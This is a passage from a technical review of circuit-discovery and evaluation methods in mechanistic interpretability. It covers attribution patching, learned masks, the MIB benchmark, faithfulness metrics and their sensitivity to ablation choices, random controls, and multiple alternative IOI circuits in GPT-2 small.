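Results on IOI were less encouraging. With the logit difference as the metric, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores soon passed 0.8. EAP-IG's scores correlated with the real effects at above 0.8 on all six tasks, and EAP's correlation was lower on each. But EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the true values. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few dozen most important edges better.

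Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, traced many of the components that attribution patching misses to two causes. One is saturated attention, which is an example in real models of the flat region in min(a, 1). If a head puts 99.9% of its attention on one token, a slight change to its query barely changes the weight, so the gradient is close to zero, even though the corrupted query might shift the attention to other tokens. Their method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

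The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 on the metric and an indirect effect of −0.90 through later layers, so its true total effect is 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −1.00, an error of about a tenth, the estimated total is zero. AtP* reduces this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, calculating a new estimate each time, and averaging the sizes of the estimates. When the blocked layer is the one that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 1.00, the direct effect alone. Calculating these estimates takes one backward pass per layer.

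### Learned masks

A different approach is to search for the whole circuit at once. Each edge gets a mask value z between 0 and 1, which mixes its clean and corrupted values:

value sent = z × clean value + (1 − z) × corrupted value

Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together to minimise

loss = difference from the full model's output + λ × penalty for edges left open

At the end, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Because the masks change together, the search can detect that two edges are useful only as a pair. The penalty still favours dropping one of two edges that have the same effect.

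Bayat Makou and colleagues review two methods of this kind. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, found circuits in GPT-2 that were as faithful as those from ACDC or EAP but had less than half as many edges. It also works on CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times larger than the models that automated searches usually handle. DiscoGP, from Yu and colleagues, learns masks for individual weights as well as edges, so it can also remove parts of a component.

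A flexible search may also find a subnetwork that scores well when there is no circuit to find. Conmy and colleagues tested this by running Subnetwork Probing, an older masking method that they adapted to use corrupted activations, on networks with scrambled weights. To some extent, it still found subnetworks that scored well. The effect was stronger with zero ablation than with corrupted activations, and ACDC was less prone to it. Makelov and colleagues similarly found an MLP direction in a block with random weights.

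### Circuits that depend on position

Each unit in the original IOI circuit is a head at a particular position, such as a duplicate token head at the second "John". Most automated searches ignore position and either keep or remove each edge at all positions.

Circuit searches that don't distinguish token positions can miss an effect. Suppose an edge scores +0.3 at one token and −0.3 at another. If the search adds up the scores, the sum is 0 and it discards the edge. Such searches can also merge two roles. In the Docstring model, a head in layer 1 does different jobs at two positions, and Conmy and colleagues note that their ACDC circuit can't distinguish them. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Haklay and colleagues (2025) found that adding up edge scores across positions misses relevant edges and includes irrelevant ones.

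Searching each position separately multiplies the number of edges by the number of tokens. It also requires prompts whose tokens line up. Such prompts are easy to write with templates, as in the IOI task, but harder to find in ordinary text, where the fifth token may be a verb in one sentence and a name in the next.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each new search method tended to come with its own tests, which made the methods hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a common benchmark with fixed prompts, corrupted versions and a private test set. It has four tasks:

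- IOI
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt
- ARC, a set of school science questions

The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Some combinations of model and task aren't useful, since GPT-2 small gets 92% of the IOI prompts right but at most 9% on any of the other tasks. A fifth model was trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so the edges a method finds can be checked directly against it.

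For the other models, the benchmark calculates the faithfulness f of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them:

f = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

It then reports two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as the share of edges rises from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and lower is better. If a method's circuits exaggerated the behaviour, with f around 1.3 at nearly every size, it would have an excellent CPR of about 1.3 but a CMD of about 0.3. CPR suits a search for the components that support a behaviour, while a method can also improve its CMD by finding those that oppose it.

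Attribution methods and learned masks ranked highest. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, EAP-IG had the best average. A separate part of the benchmark compares ways of finding a variable inside an activation. DAS, the method behind the disputed MLP direction, did best there, and SAE features did no better than neurons.

Researchers still favour EAP-IG. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) recommend it as the default in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which accompanies their release of software with thirteen search algorithms. They had tested six of these on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The toolkit also includes EAP-GP, a newer variant that chooses its blended inputs according to how the model responds and needs about twice as much computation. They caution that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods,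 so a benchmark result may not hold for other ablations.

The benchmark's areas also barely reflect performance on very small circuits. As the formula is written, circuits with up to 2% of the edges account for 2% of the area, and circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for 90% of it. A method could rank first and still do badly at the sizes that people can hope to interpret.

### ACDC and EAP-IG at the same size

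Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP-IG on small circuits. The model had to copy a target word from earlier in the prompt, which consisted of five random words, the target, ten other words and then the first five again. For each ACDC circuit, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and kept as many top-ranked edges as that circuit had.

In the Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%. (An appendix gives the same EAP-IG range for the four larger models, which would include the 160M model.) EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reach half of the full model's accuracy. In the larger models, it needed 14% to 27% of the graph's edges.

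The gap is large, but the comparison favours ACDC in two ways. The researchers chose ACDC's thresholds partly by requiring its circuits to keep at least 80% of the model's accuracy, so they compared circuits at sizes where ACDC was already known to work. They also built the EAP-IG circuits by taking the top-ranked edges, which can cut components off from the input. Hanna and colleagues had used a greedy selection because they found it gives more faithful circuits than taking the top edges.

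Accuracy is also a stricter measure than the benchmark's logit difference. A circuit can preserve the model's preference for the right answer over one wrong answer but still rank a third word first, which accuracy scores as a complete failure. So EAP-IG can be the best method on average over the benchmark's tasks and sizes even if its top-ranked edges fail to form a working circuit on a copying task. For small circuits, the Pythia result is a good reason to run the circuit a ranking produces before trusting the ranking.

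### From candidates to locations

A gradient score estimates the effect of an intervention without running it. The estimate can be near zero for an essential component, as in the min(a, 1) example, or several times larger than the true effect. Some edges will also always rank highest, even if the model can't do the task or spreads the work so widely that no small set matters. The highest-scoring edges are therefore candidates, and a location claim about them needs to be tested with actual ablation or patching.

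This checking is practical because it covers only a short list. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, one for each neuron at each position, which is too many to patch one by one. Kramár and colleagues rank them with attribution patching, then go down the ranking, actually patch each candidate and discard the false positives. For edges, Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that survive. On Docstring, this combination matched the published circuit better than EAP alone.

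Checking only the top-ranked components can't show whether the ranking missed others that matter. To estimate how much it missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components together. If the subsets have little effect, a large missed effect is unlikely, and the method gives a statistical bound on its size.

Patching subsets can also reveal components that even perfect scores for single components would miss. In an OR circuit, where either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour, patching one alone has no effect, but patching a subset that contains both disrupts the behaviour. If each remaining component has a one-half chance of being in a given subset, about a quarter of the subsets will contain both A and B.

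## Testing a whole circuit: faithfulness, completeness, minimality and random controls

A search such as ACDC or EAP-IG produces a set of components or edges, and testing its members one at a time can't show whether the whole set accounts for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three scores for the whole set (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) and applied them to their 26 IOI heads. Researchers still use these scores, but the values depend heavily on the method used to remove the rest of the network.

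### The three scores

Let M be the full model and F(M) its average logit difference. F(C) is the average logit difference when the researcher replaces the output of every head outside circuit C with that head's average output on sentences with three different names. C \ K is the circuit without a subset K of its heads, and M \ K is the full model without those heads.

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

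incompleteness for K = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

minimality score of head v, given K = |F(C \ (K and v)) − F(C \ K)|

A good circuit has a small faithfulness gap and low incompleteness for every K. For each head v, at least one K should also give a high minimality score.

For the IOI circuit, F(M) is 3.56 and the faithfulness gap is 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit can have no faithfulness gap and still leave out half of what the model uses. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and produces a logit difference of 3 with either one or both. A researcher who finds only C₁ measures 3 for the circuit and 3 for the model. But if the researcher removes C₁ from both, the circuit scores 0, while the model still scores 3 through C₂. The incompleteness for K = C₁ is therefore 3.

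With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible subsets K, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. They tried ten random subsets, each class of heads, and ten subsets from a greedy search that picked heads one by one to make the incompleteness as large as possible. The random subsets and the classes had low incompleteness scores. The greedy search produced subsets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. The damaged circuit and the damaged model differ only in the heads outside the circuit, so those heads must have a large joint effect once K is removed. They may be further backups that do little in the intact model. The greedy subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them.

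The full model passes the faithfulness and completeness tests perfectly, because both would compare it with itself. The minimality test therefore checks for unnecessary components. In the example with two circuits, removing one head from C₁ has no effect while C₂ still works, so the researcher has to remove C₂ first (K = C₂) to see the head's contribution. For every head in the IOI circuit, some K gave a score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, which is a lenient threshold.

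Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller circuit of 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two heads each from the induction, duplicate token and previous token classes. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit. It did much worse than the larger circuit on completeness when they removed random subsets or whole classes, because the full model has backups that the small circuit lacks. But when they used a greedy search to look for the worst subsets to remove, both circuits had similarly high incompleteness.

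### Scores above 100%

Many papers report faithfulness as a ratio, F(C) / F(M), which can exceed 1 because components outside the circuit may work against the behaviour. Suppose some heads add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 1.5, so the model scores 3.5. A circuit with only the helpful heads scores 5, which is 143% of the model's score. This circuit exaggerates the model's preference and is as unfaithful as one that scores 57%.

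The effects of omitted heads can also cancel out. The 13-head circuit leaves out both the negative name movers and the backup name movers, which may be why its logit difference is so close to the full model's.

Some papers, including the MIB benchmark's, first measure the model's score with everything ablated, then subtract it from both the circuit's score and the full model's score. This can change the percentage a lot. With the earlier pair of John and Mary prompts, a circuit with no preference between the names scores 0% by the plain ratio, but 49% after this subtraction if the replacement values come from the corrupted prompt.

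### One circuit under many tests

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that no two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had used the same procedure to test their circuits. They then scored the IOI circuit in several ways, changing one part of the test at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
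| Replace the signal on every edge outside the circuit, instead of the output of every head outside it | Much higher |
| Use activations from single three-name sentences instead of an average | Lower (statistically significant for heads but not for edges) |
| Ignore the token positions in the circuit's definition | Lower |
| Average the replacement values over more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first | Higher than with the recipient first |
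| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, but tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues tested the connections at those positions, the median score was well over 100%. Cutting every connection outside the circuit removes more of the network than replacing the heads outside it, so the extra connections that were cut had presumably been lowering the logit difference on balance.

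The order of averaging matters because some prompts have a logit difference close to zero. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found real prompts with percentages in the tens of thousands. Even without these outliers, the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. A circuit that matches the model on average can therefore be far off on many individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases too.

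Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When the whole model is mean-ablated, it still gets about a third of the answers right by chance. When the replacement activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it gets none right, because those activations promote a wrong answer. The circuit's accuracy also fell to zero with these replacements. Miller and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation, because the original researchers only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not the complete circuit.

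Miller and colleagues also explain an odd result from the tests of ACDC. Conmy and colleagues had found that ACDC recovered the circuits of two compiled toy transformers perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but poorly when it used corrupted activations. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". It has an edge that carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zeroing this edge breaks the model, but resampling its signal from another input changes nothing, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues scored the searches against the edges that matter under resampling, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

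So even when researchers know exactly what program a network runs, they can't say which circuit is correct without naming the ablation. For IOI, Miller and colleagues argue that zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who wants only the part that chooses between names. They also think a researcher who specifies edges should test edges, and one who specifies positions should test those positions. For the other choices, there is often no single right answer.

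### Twelve circuits, two replacement values

Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI and Greater-Than in six models. They scored each circuit twice, first replacing everything outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt, then with zeros. They call the first score patching and the second ablation, but the two differ mainly in the replacement value.

| Model | IOI, corrupted activations | IOI, zeros | Greater-Than, corrupted activations | Greater-Than, zeros |
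|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.973 | 0.700 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 | 0.978 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.346 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.951 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Phi-2 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

All twelve circuits score at least 0.91 when corrupted activations replace those of the components outside the circuit, but the scores range from 0.24 to 1.00 when zeros replace them. Corrupted activations still supply everything the two prompts have in common, such as the grammar of the sentence and any constant offsets, while zeros supply nothing. The Gemma circuit for IOI seems to contain what the model needs to tell the two prompts apart, but not what it needs to work without the other components.

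The high scores are also less impressive because each of these circuits keeps about 70% of the model's heads and MLP blocks (371 of 528 in Llama-3.2-1B).

Changing the replacement value can also change which search method scores higher. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-GP's circuit scored 1.000 with corrupted activations and 0.217 with zeros. The circuit from IBCircuit, a method that learns a mask, scored 0.490 with corrupted activations and 0.709 with zeros.

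The most extreme disagreement came from a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With corrupted activations outside the circuit, it recovered 85% of the gap in the refusal metric between harmful and benign requests. With those activations set to zero instead, its score was −2.61, meaning the isolated circuit scored lower on the refusal metric for harmful requests than the intact model did for benign ones. Someone who saw only the 85% might assume that protecting these components would be enough to preserve the refusals.

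### Keeping components or keeping edges

Many circuit searches return a list of edges, and there are two ways to test the resulting circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the listed edges, while a component-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that sends at least one listed edge. For example, if a head is in the circuit only because of its edge to one later head, the component-level test also keeps its connections to every other later component.

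Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on their copying circuits in Pythia models. A circuit's accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the component-level test than with only its own edges. A circuit that barely works with its own edges can therefore look almost as good as the full model when the researcher restores its components' other connections. According to their review, most circuit studies test at the component level.

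A location claim names components without specifying how they connect, so component-level testing is the right choice. The researcher should then report how many components the circuit uses, since a circuit with 3% of the edges could include a much larger share of the components. Reporting the small edge count alongside the component-level accuracy makes the circuit look smaller and more accurate than it is.

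Miller and colleagues found higher scores for the IOI circuit when they tested edges, but the difference from these results may come from their metric. They used the logit difference, which can rise above the full model's value when the test cuts connections that oppose the right answer. Accuracy can't be inflated this way, because it doesn't depend on how strongly the model prefers the right answer.

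Bayat Makou and colleagues also use different formulas for some of the standard terms. Their faithfulness score is a KL divergence, and their minimality score is the share of edges that the circuit keeps. They test necessity by removing the circuit from the model, which left accuracy at zero in 69 of 75 cases and at most 0.44% in the rest. A circuit can pass this test easily, because removing one indispensable early connection, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, is enough to disable the model.

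### Causal scrubbing

None of these scores measures what the components do. In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which tests a circuit together with an explanation of each part. The researcher replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the hypothesis is that a component detects whether a number is even, so the researcher swaps in the component's activation from a different even number. If the output changes, the component must carry information beyond whether the number is even.

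Wang and colleagues apply the same logic to the S-inhibition heads. Replacing these heads' output with their output on a sentence that has other names in the same positions works less well, because the heads send information about the repeated name itself as well as its position. If they sent only the position, the replacement would work equally well.

The full method replaces activations inside and outside the circuit and treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

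A location claim doesn't explain what the components do, so it doesn't predict which of their activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing must therefore leave the activations inside the circuit unchanged. It reduces to resample ablation of everything outside the circuit, which is an ordinary faithfulness test. Miller and colleagues describe a similar simplification in later work on path patching, which dropped the explanations and tested only whether a path matters.

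### Random sets of the same size

A faithfulness score of 0.9 means little if any set of the same size would score 0.8. The usual control is therefore to score many random sets with the same number of components or edges. Seth and colleagues' toolkit reports how far the circuit stands out from them:

z = (circuit's score − average score of random sets) / standard deviation of the random scores

All twelve circuits scored higher than random sets. On IOI, the circuit scored 7.2 times the random-set average in Llama-3.2-1B but only 1.2 times the average in Gemma-2-2B. The Gemma circuit scored 1.000 with corrupted activations, but a random 70% of that model is apparently almost as good as the 70% that the search selected, so the perfect score is little evidence for the choice of components. In seven of the twelve cases, the random sets scored zero or less, so the ratio is not meaningful.

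Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. A circuit no better than a random set would beat all 100 about once in 101 tries. But the random edges did not have to connect to one another. In Pythia-1.4B the circuits keep about 3% of the edges, and a random 3% will almost never include a complete route from the repeated words to the output. Beating such sets shows that a circuit is a working subnetwork, but not that it is better than other working subnetworks.

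Comparison with a fully random set leaves open the possibility that any components from the same part of the network, or any high-scoring connections, would have worked as well. Two stricter controls rule this out. Huang drew the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, and Punzo and colleagues compared their top 20 connections with other highly ranked sets of 20.

Shi and colleagues (2024) developed formal hypothesis tests for claims about circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite that work and a study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs, which an average over the standard templates would hide.

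### Random damage of the same size

Another control tests the same component but randomises the change made to its output. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average, which shifts the residual stream by the difference between the two. Some points in a network may be so sensitive that any shift of that size would impair performance, whatever the component had computed.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence by updating a running state. For each block, they measured accuracy on 50,000 images after mean ablation. They then took the shift that mean ablation causes in the residual stream, shuffled its entries, and added the result to the stream at the same place. The shuffled shift has the same length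 as the original but no relation to what the block computed.

content effect = accuracy with the shuffled shift − accuracy with the real ablation

In the smallest model, removing one of the 12 blocks lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The content effect averaged −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Only one block's removal did significantly more damage than adding the shuffled shift. So removing a block from this model lowers accuracy, but for most blocks, any equally large disturbance at the same point would lower it about as much.

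The same test can detect content effects, since it found significant ones in seven of the 12 attention layers of DeiT-Small and eight of the 12 in Swin-T, two image models without Mamba blocks. MambaVision's results differ partly because intervening on a single block does so little damage. Relative to that damage, content effects in the smallest MambaVision model were 0.20, close to Swin-T's 0.24 and much smaller than DeiT-Small's 0.91.

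The conclusion also changes when several blocks are removed at once. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest model lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate effects. Shuffled shifts at the same six places lowered it by only 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage so that the shifts could add up as the real ones do. The blocks' computations therefore matter a great deal, but when only one block is missing, the others seem to compensate.

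A single random draw is not enough for this kind of control. In the largest MambaVision model, three blocks appeared to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points when Kousar and Zia used one shuffle. With ten shuffles, the effects shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09 and were no longer significant.

Shuffling also has a weakness, because it can move a large value into a normally small entry, which may be unusually harmful. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled shift caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with only 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the experiment in MambaVision, flipping signs at random instead of shuffling so that every entry kept its original size. The average result was almost the same.

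### Testing many components

If a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the usual 5% level, about seven will look significant even if none has any effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each head needs a p-value below about 0.00035. Kousar and Zia used the Holm correction, which is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. A researcher can also choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another, as Huang did.

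Statistical significance is still a weak standard for a location claim. Almost every component of a network has some effect on the output, however small, and a researcher can detect it with enough prompts. The threshold τ in the definition of a location claim therefore has to specify how large an effect counts. A claim that a component doesn't matter also needs a threshold, since a non-significant result may only mean that the researcher used too few prompts. To test such a claim, Kousar and Zia chose a margin of 0.10 percentage points before their main experiments and checked whether the whole 90% interval for the average effect fell inside it.

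### Intervals that allow repeated checking

Researchers often look at their results while an experiment is running and stop when the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for one look at a sample size fixed in advance, and each extra look is another chance to see a misleading result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts confidence sequences to this problem. A confidence sequence gives one interval for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value.

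To use it, the researcher first has to define the quantity in question:

θ = average of Y(x, i) over inputs x from D and interventions i from Π

Here Y is a score between 0 and 1, D is the stated collection of inputs and Π (capital pi) is the stated collection of interventions. If the experiment always patches the same set of heads, Π contains just one intervention.

The choice of Π can matter more than the sampling error. One of Asiaee's experiments applied matching interventions to a digit classifier and a compressed version of it, replacing some of their hidden values with values from another image. The two networks agreed on 98.4% of the tests when each value had a 10% chance of being replaced, but on only 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

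A simple confidence sequence is wide. With 2,000 prompts, a standard formula for scores between 0 and 1 (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a margin of ±0.030 for a single look, and the version that allows any number of looks gives ±0.070. Asiaee narrows this with a method based on betting. For each possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on whether each new score will be above or below m:

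wealth after n scores = product over t = 1 to n of (1 + λₜ × (Yₜ − m))

The gambler chooses the bet λₜ before seeing the score Yₜ. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out every m for which the wealth reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval. When the scores vary little, the wealth grows quickly at any wrong value of m, and the interval is narrow. In Asiaee's IOI experiments, the margin had fallen to about ±0.005 by 2,000 prompts.

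A researcher who scans many components and reports the best one still has to correct for the selection. Asiaee suggests dividing the 5% among the candidates or stating that the interval is too optimistic. Researchers can also use the method to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as the calculation gives those cases less weight so that θ keeps its meaning.

### Three heads or thirteen

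Asiaee applied the method to sets of IOI heads in GPT-2 small. Each test copied the heads' activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted run and measured the recovery score.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Prompts needed to establish a recovery of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 357 |

The smallest set consists of the three name movers. Adding the S-inhibition heads and then pairs of induction, duplicate token and previous token heads would give the other sizes, so the largest set may be the 13-head circuit that Wang and colleagues used for comparison.

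Going from three heads to 13 raises the recovery by only 0.008, and the two intervals, each about ±0.005, overlap slightly. Comparing the sets prompt by prompt, as Asiaee recommends for such cases, might show a real but still tiny difference. Asiaee takes the results to suggest diminishing returns once the name movers are in the set.

The additional heads still matter, though. Recovery is a denoising score, and the name movers come late in the network. Their clean activations already reflect the effects of the S-inhibition heads and everything before them, so restoring the earlier heads too adds almost nothing to the score. A high recovery score shows that the restored activations carry the answer, but not that the set includes the components that computed it. A researcher who built a circuit by adding heads until recovery stopped rising would stop at three heads.

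Clipping hides further differences. The method needs scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee counts any recovery above 1 as 1. A set whose logit difference was much larger than the model's on every prompt would therefore get a perfect score.

Replacing everything *outside* the set should distinguish three heads from 13 much more clearly, because the name movers would then no longer receive the clean signal from the S-inhibition heads that steers their attention away from "John".

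## Different circuits for the same behaviour

In Asiaee's tests on indirect object identification (IOI), a set of three attention heads and a set of thirteen had almost the same recovery score, so a good score doesn't show that a set is the only circuit for a behaviour. In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit and count how many pass.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

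In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They tested every subnetwork, or circuit, that connects the inputs to the output by deleting the rest of the network. Eighty-five of these circuits computed XOR perfectly.

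They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The average circuit had about 536 readings that fitted its activations, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits. They also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when their values are swapped between inputs. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both algorithms fitted the same network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

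As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

The count of 85 overstates the number of rival locations, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another circuit that is counted separately. A minimality test would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. XOR is also an easy test to pass, because apart from a little noise there are only four possible inputs for a circuit to get right.

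### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used the learned-mask method DiscoGP. After finding one circuit, R, they ran the search again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

overlap penalty = (1 / number of edges in the model) × sum over edges in R of (how strongly the new mask favours the edge, from 0 to 1)

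The search minimises this penalty together with terms for accuracy, size and completeness. Chen and colleagues judge completeness by whether the rest of the model fails at the task without the circuit. They test a circuit by setting all other edges to zero, and count an answer as correct if the right name is more probable than the wrong one.

On IOI, the penalised search found two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289. Both were 100% accurate, and they shared 96 of their combined 2,351 edges, or 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. It is small, but about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. Two runs without the penalty, differing only in their random seeds, shared 18.5% of their edges. On eight other datasets, covering grammar and the Docstring task, the penalised search found pairs of circuits that shared 5%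 to 11% of their edges, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

Location claims are about components, though, and the two circuits look much more alike when compared by component. Each uses about 70% of the nodes in the graph, and 64% of the nodes used by either circuit are used by both. For random sets of the same sizes, this overlap would be about 54%. The search limited the number of edges, not components, so it doesn't show whether two different *small* sets of heads could each do the task.

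The accuracy measure also makes alternatives easier to find, because a circuit only has to rank one name above the other. Chen and colleagues ran another mask method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. When they trained the masks only to pick the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6% of their edges. When they trained the masks to match the model's probabilities for every word, the lowest overlap was 34%. They suggest that the second objective keeps edges unrelated to the task. This may be true, but the comparison also shows that a stricter definition of the behaviour leaves fewer alternatives.

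### Twenty runs and a common core

Chen and colleagues repeated the penalised IOI search until they had 20 circuits, which averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. Without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit. They conclude that the runs do not converge on a common core.

The results suggest that the 20 circuits share a very small core of 11 edges. The number of edges common to every run can only fall as more runs are added, so a small number is unsurprising. If edges had been picked at random in each run, the chance of even one appearing in all 20 would be practically zero. A circuit made from just those 11 edges still chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

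### Three edges through a negative name mover

Chen and colleagues then searched the 11 edges for the smallest set that still worked, and found a chain of three:

input → first MLP block → values of head 10.7 → output

With every other edge in the model set to zero, this chain picks the right name 86.7% of the time. That is odd because Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7, a negative name mover, works against the right answer.

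The wiring suggests an explanation, although Chen and colleagues don't test it. Nothing feeds the head's queries or keys in this circuit, so its attention can't depend on the words and should be spread evenly over the sentence. The wrong name occurs twice and the right name once, so a head that lowers the logit of every name it attends to will lower the wrong name's logit more, leaving the right one ahead. In the intact model, the same head attends mostly to the right name and lowers its logit instead. If this explanation is correct, the three edges are sufficient for the task but use a shortcut that GPT-2 small doesn't normally use.

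Chen and colleagues also cut the three edges in the otherwise intact model.

| Edges cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues take the small effect of a single cut as evidence that no edge is indispensable. The effect of a second cut is harder to explain. The edges form a chain, so one cut already stops the signal that passes along all three. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is gone, cutting the edge into the head's values can affect the answer only through the few components that come after the head, yet accuracy falls from 99.8% to 31.6%. A backup could explain why the first cut does little harm, but not why a second cut to the same chain does so much. The accuracy is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model prefers the wrong name on most prompts. They offer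 no explanation, and the result needs repeating, preferably with the logit difference, before others rely heavily on it.

As a group, the three edges do seem hard to replace. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from their search, they found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They then split the prompts by the order of the names, and for each order they found accurate circuits without the three edges. They conclude that the edges only look indispensable because IOI combines two tasks. But fixing the order makes the task much easier, because the right answer is then always the first name mentioned, or always the second, and a circuit can copy it without detecting which name is repeated. The split therefore doesn't show that IOI itself can be done without these edges.

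### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. The effects of a model's edges are superposed, meaning they add up in the same outputs, so different combinations of edges can have nearly the same total effect.

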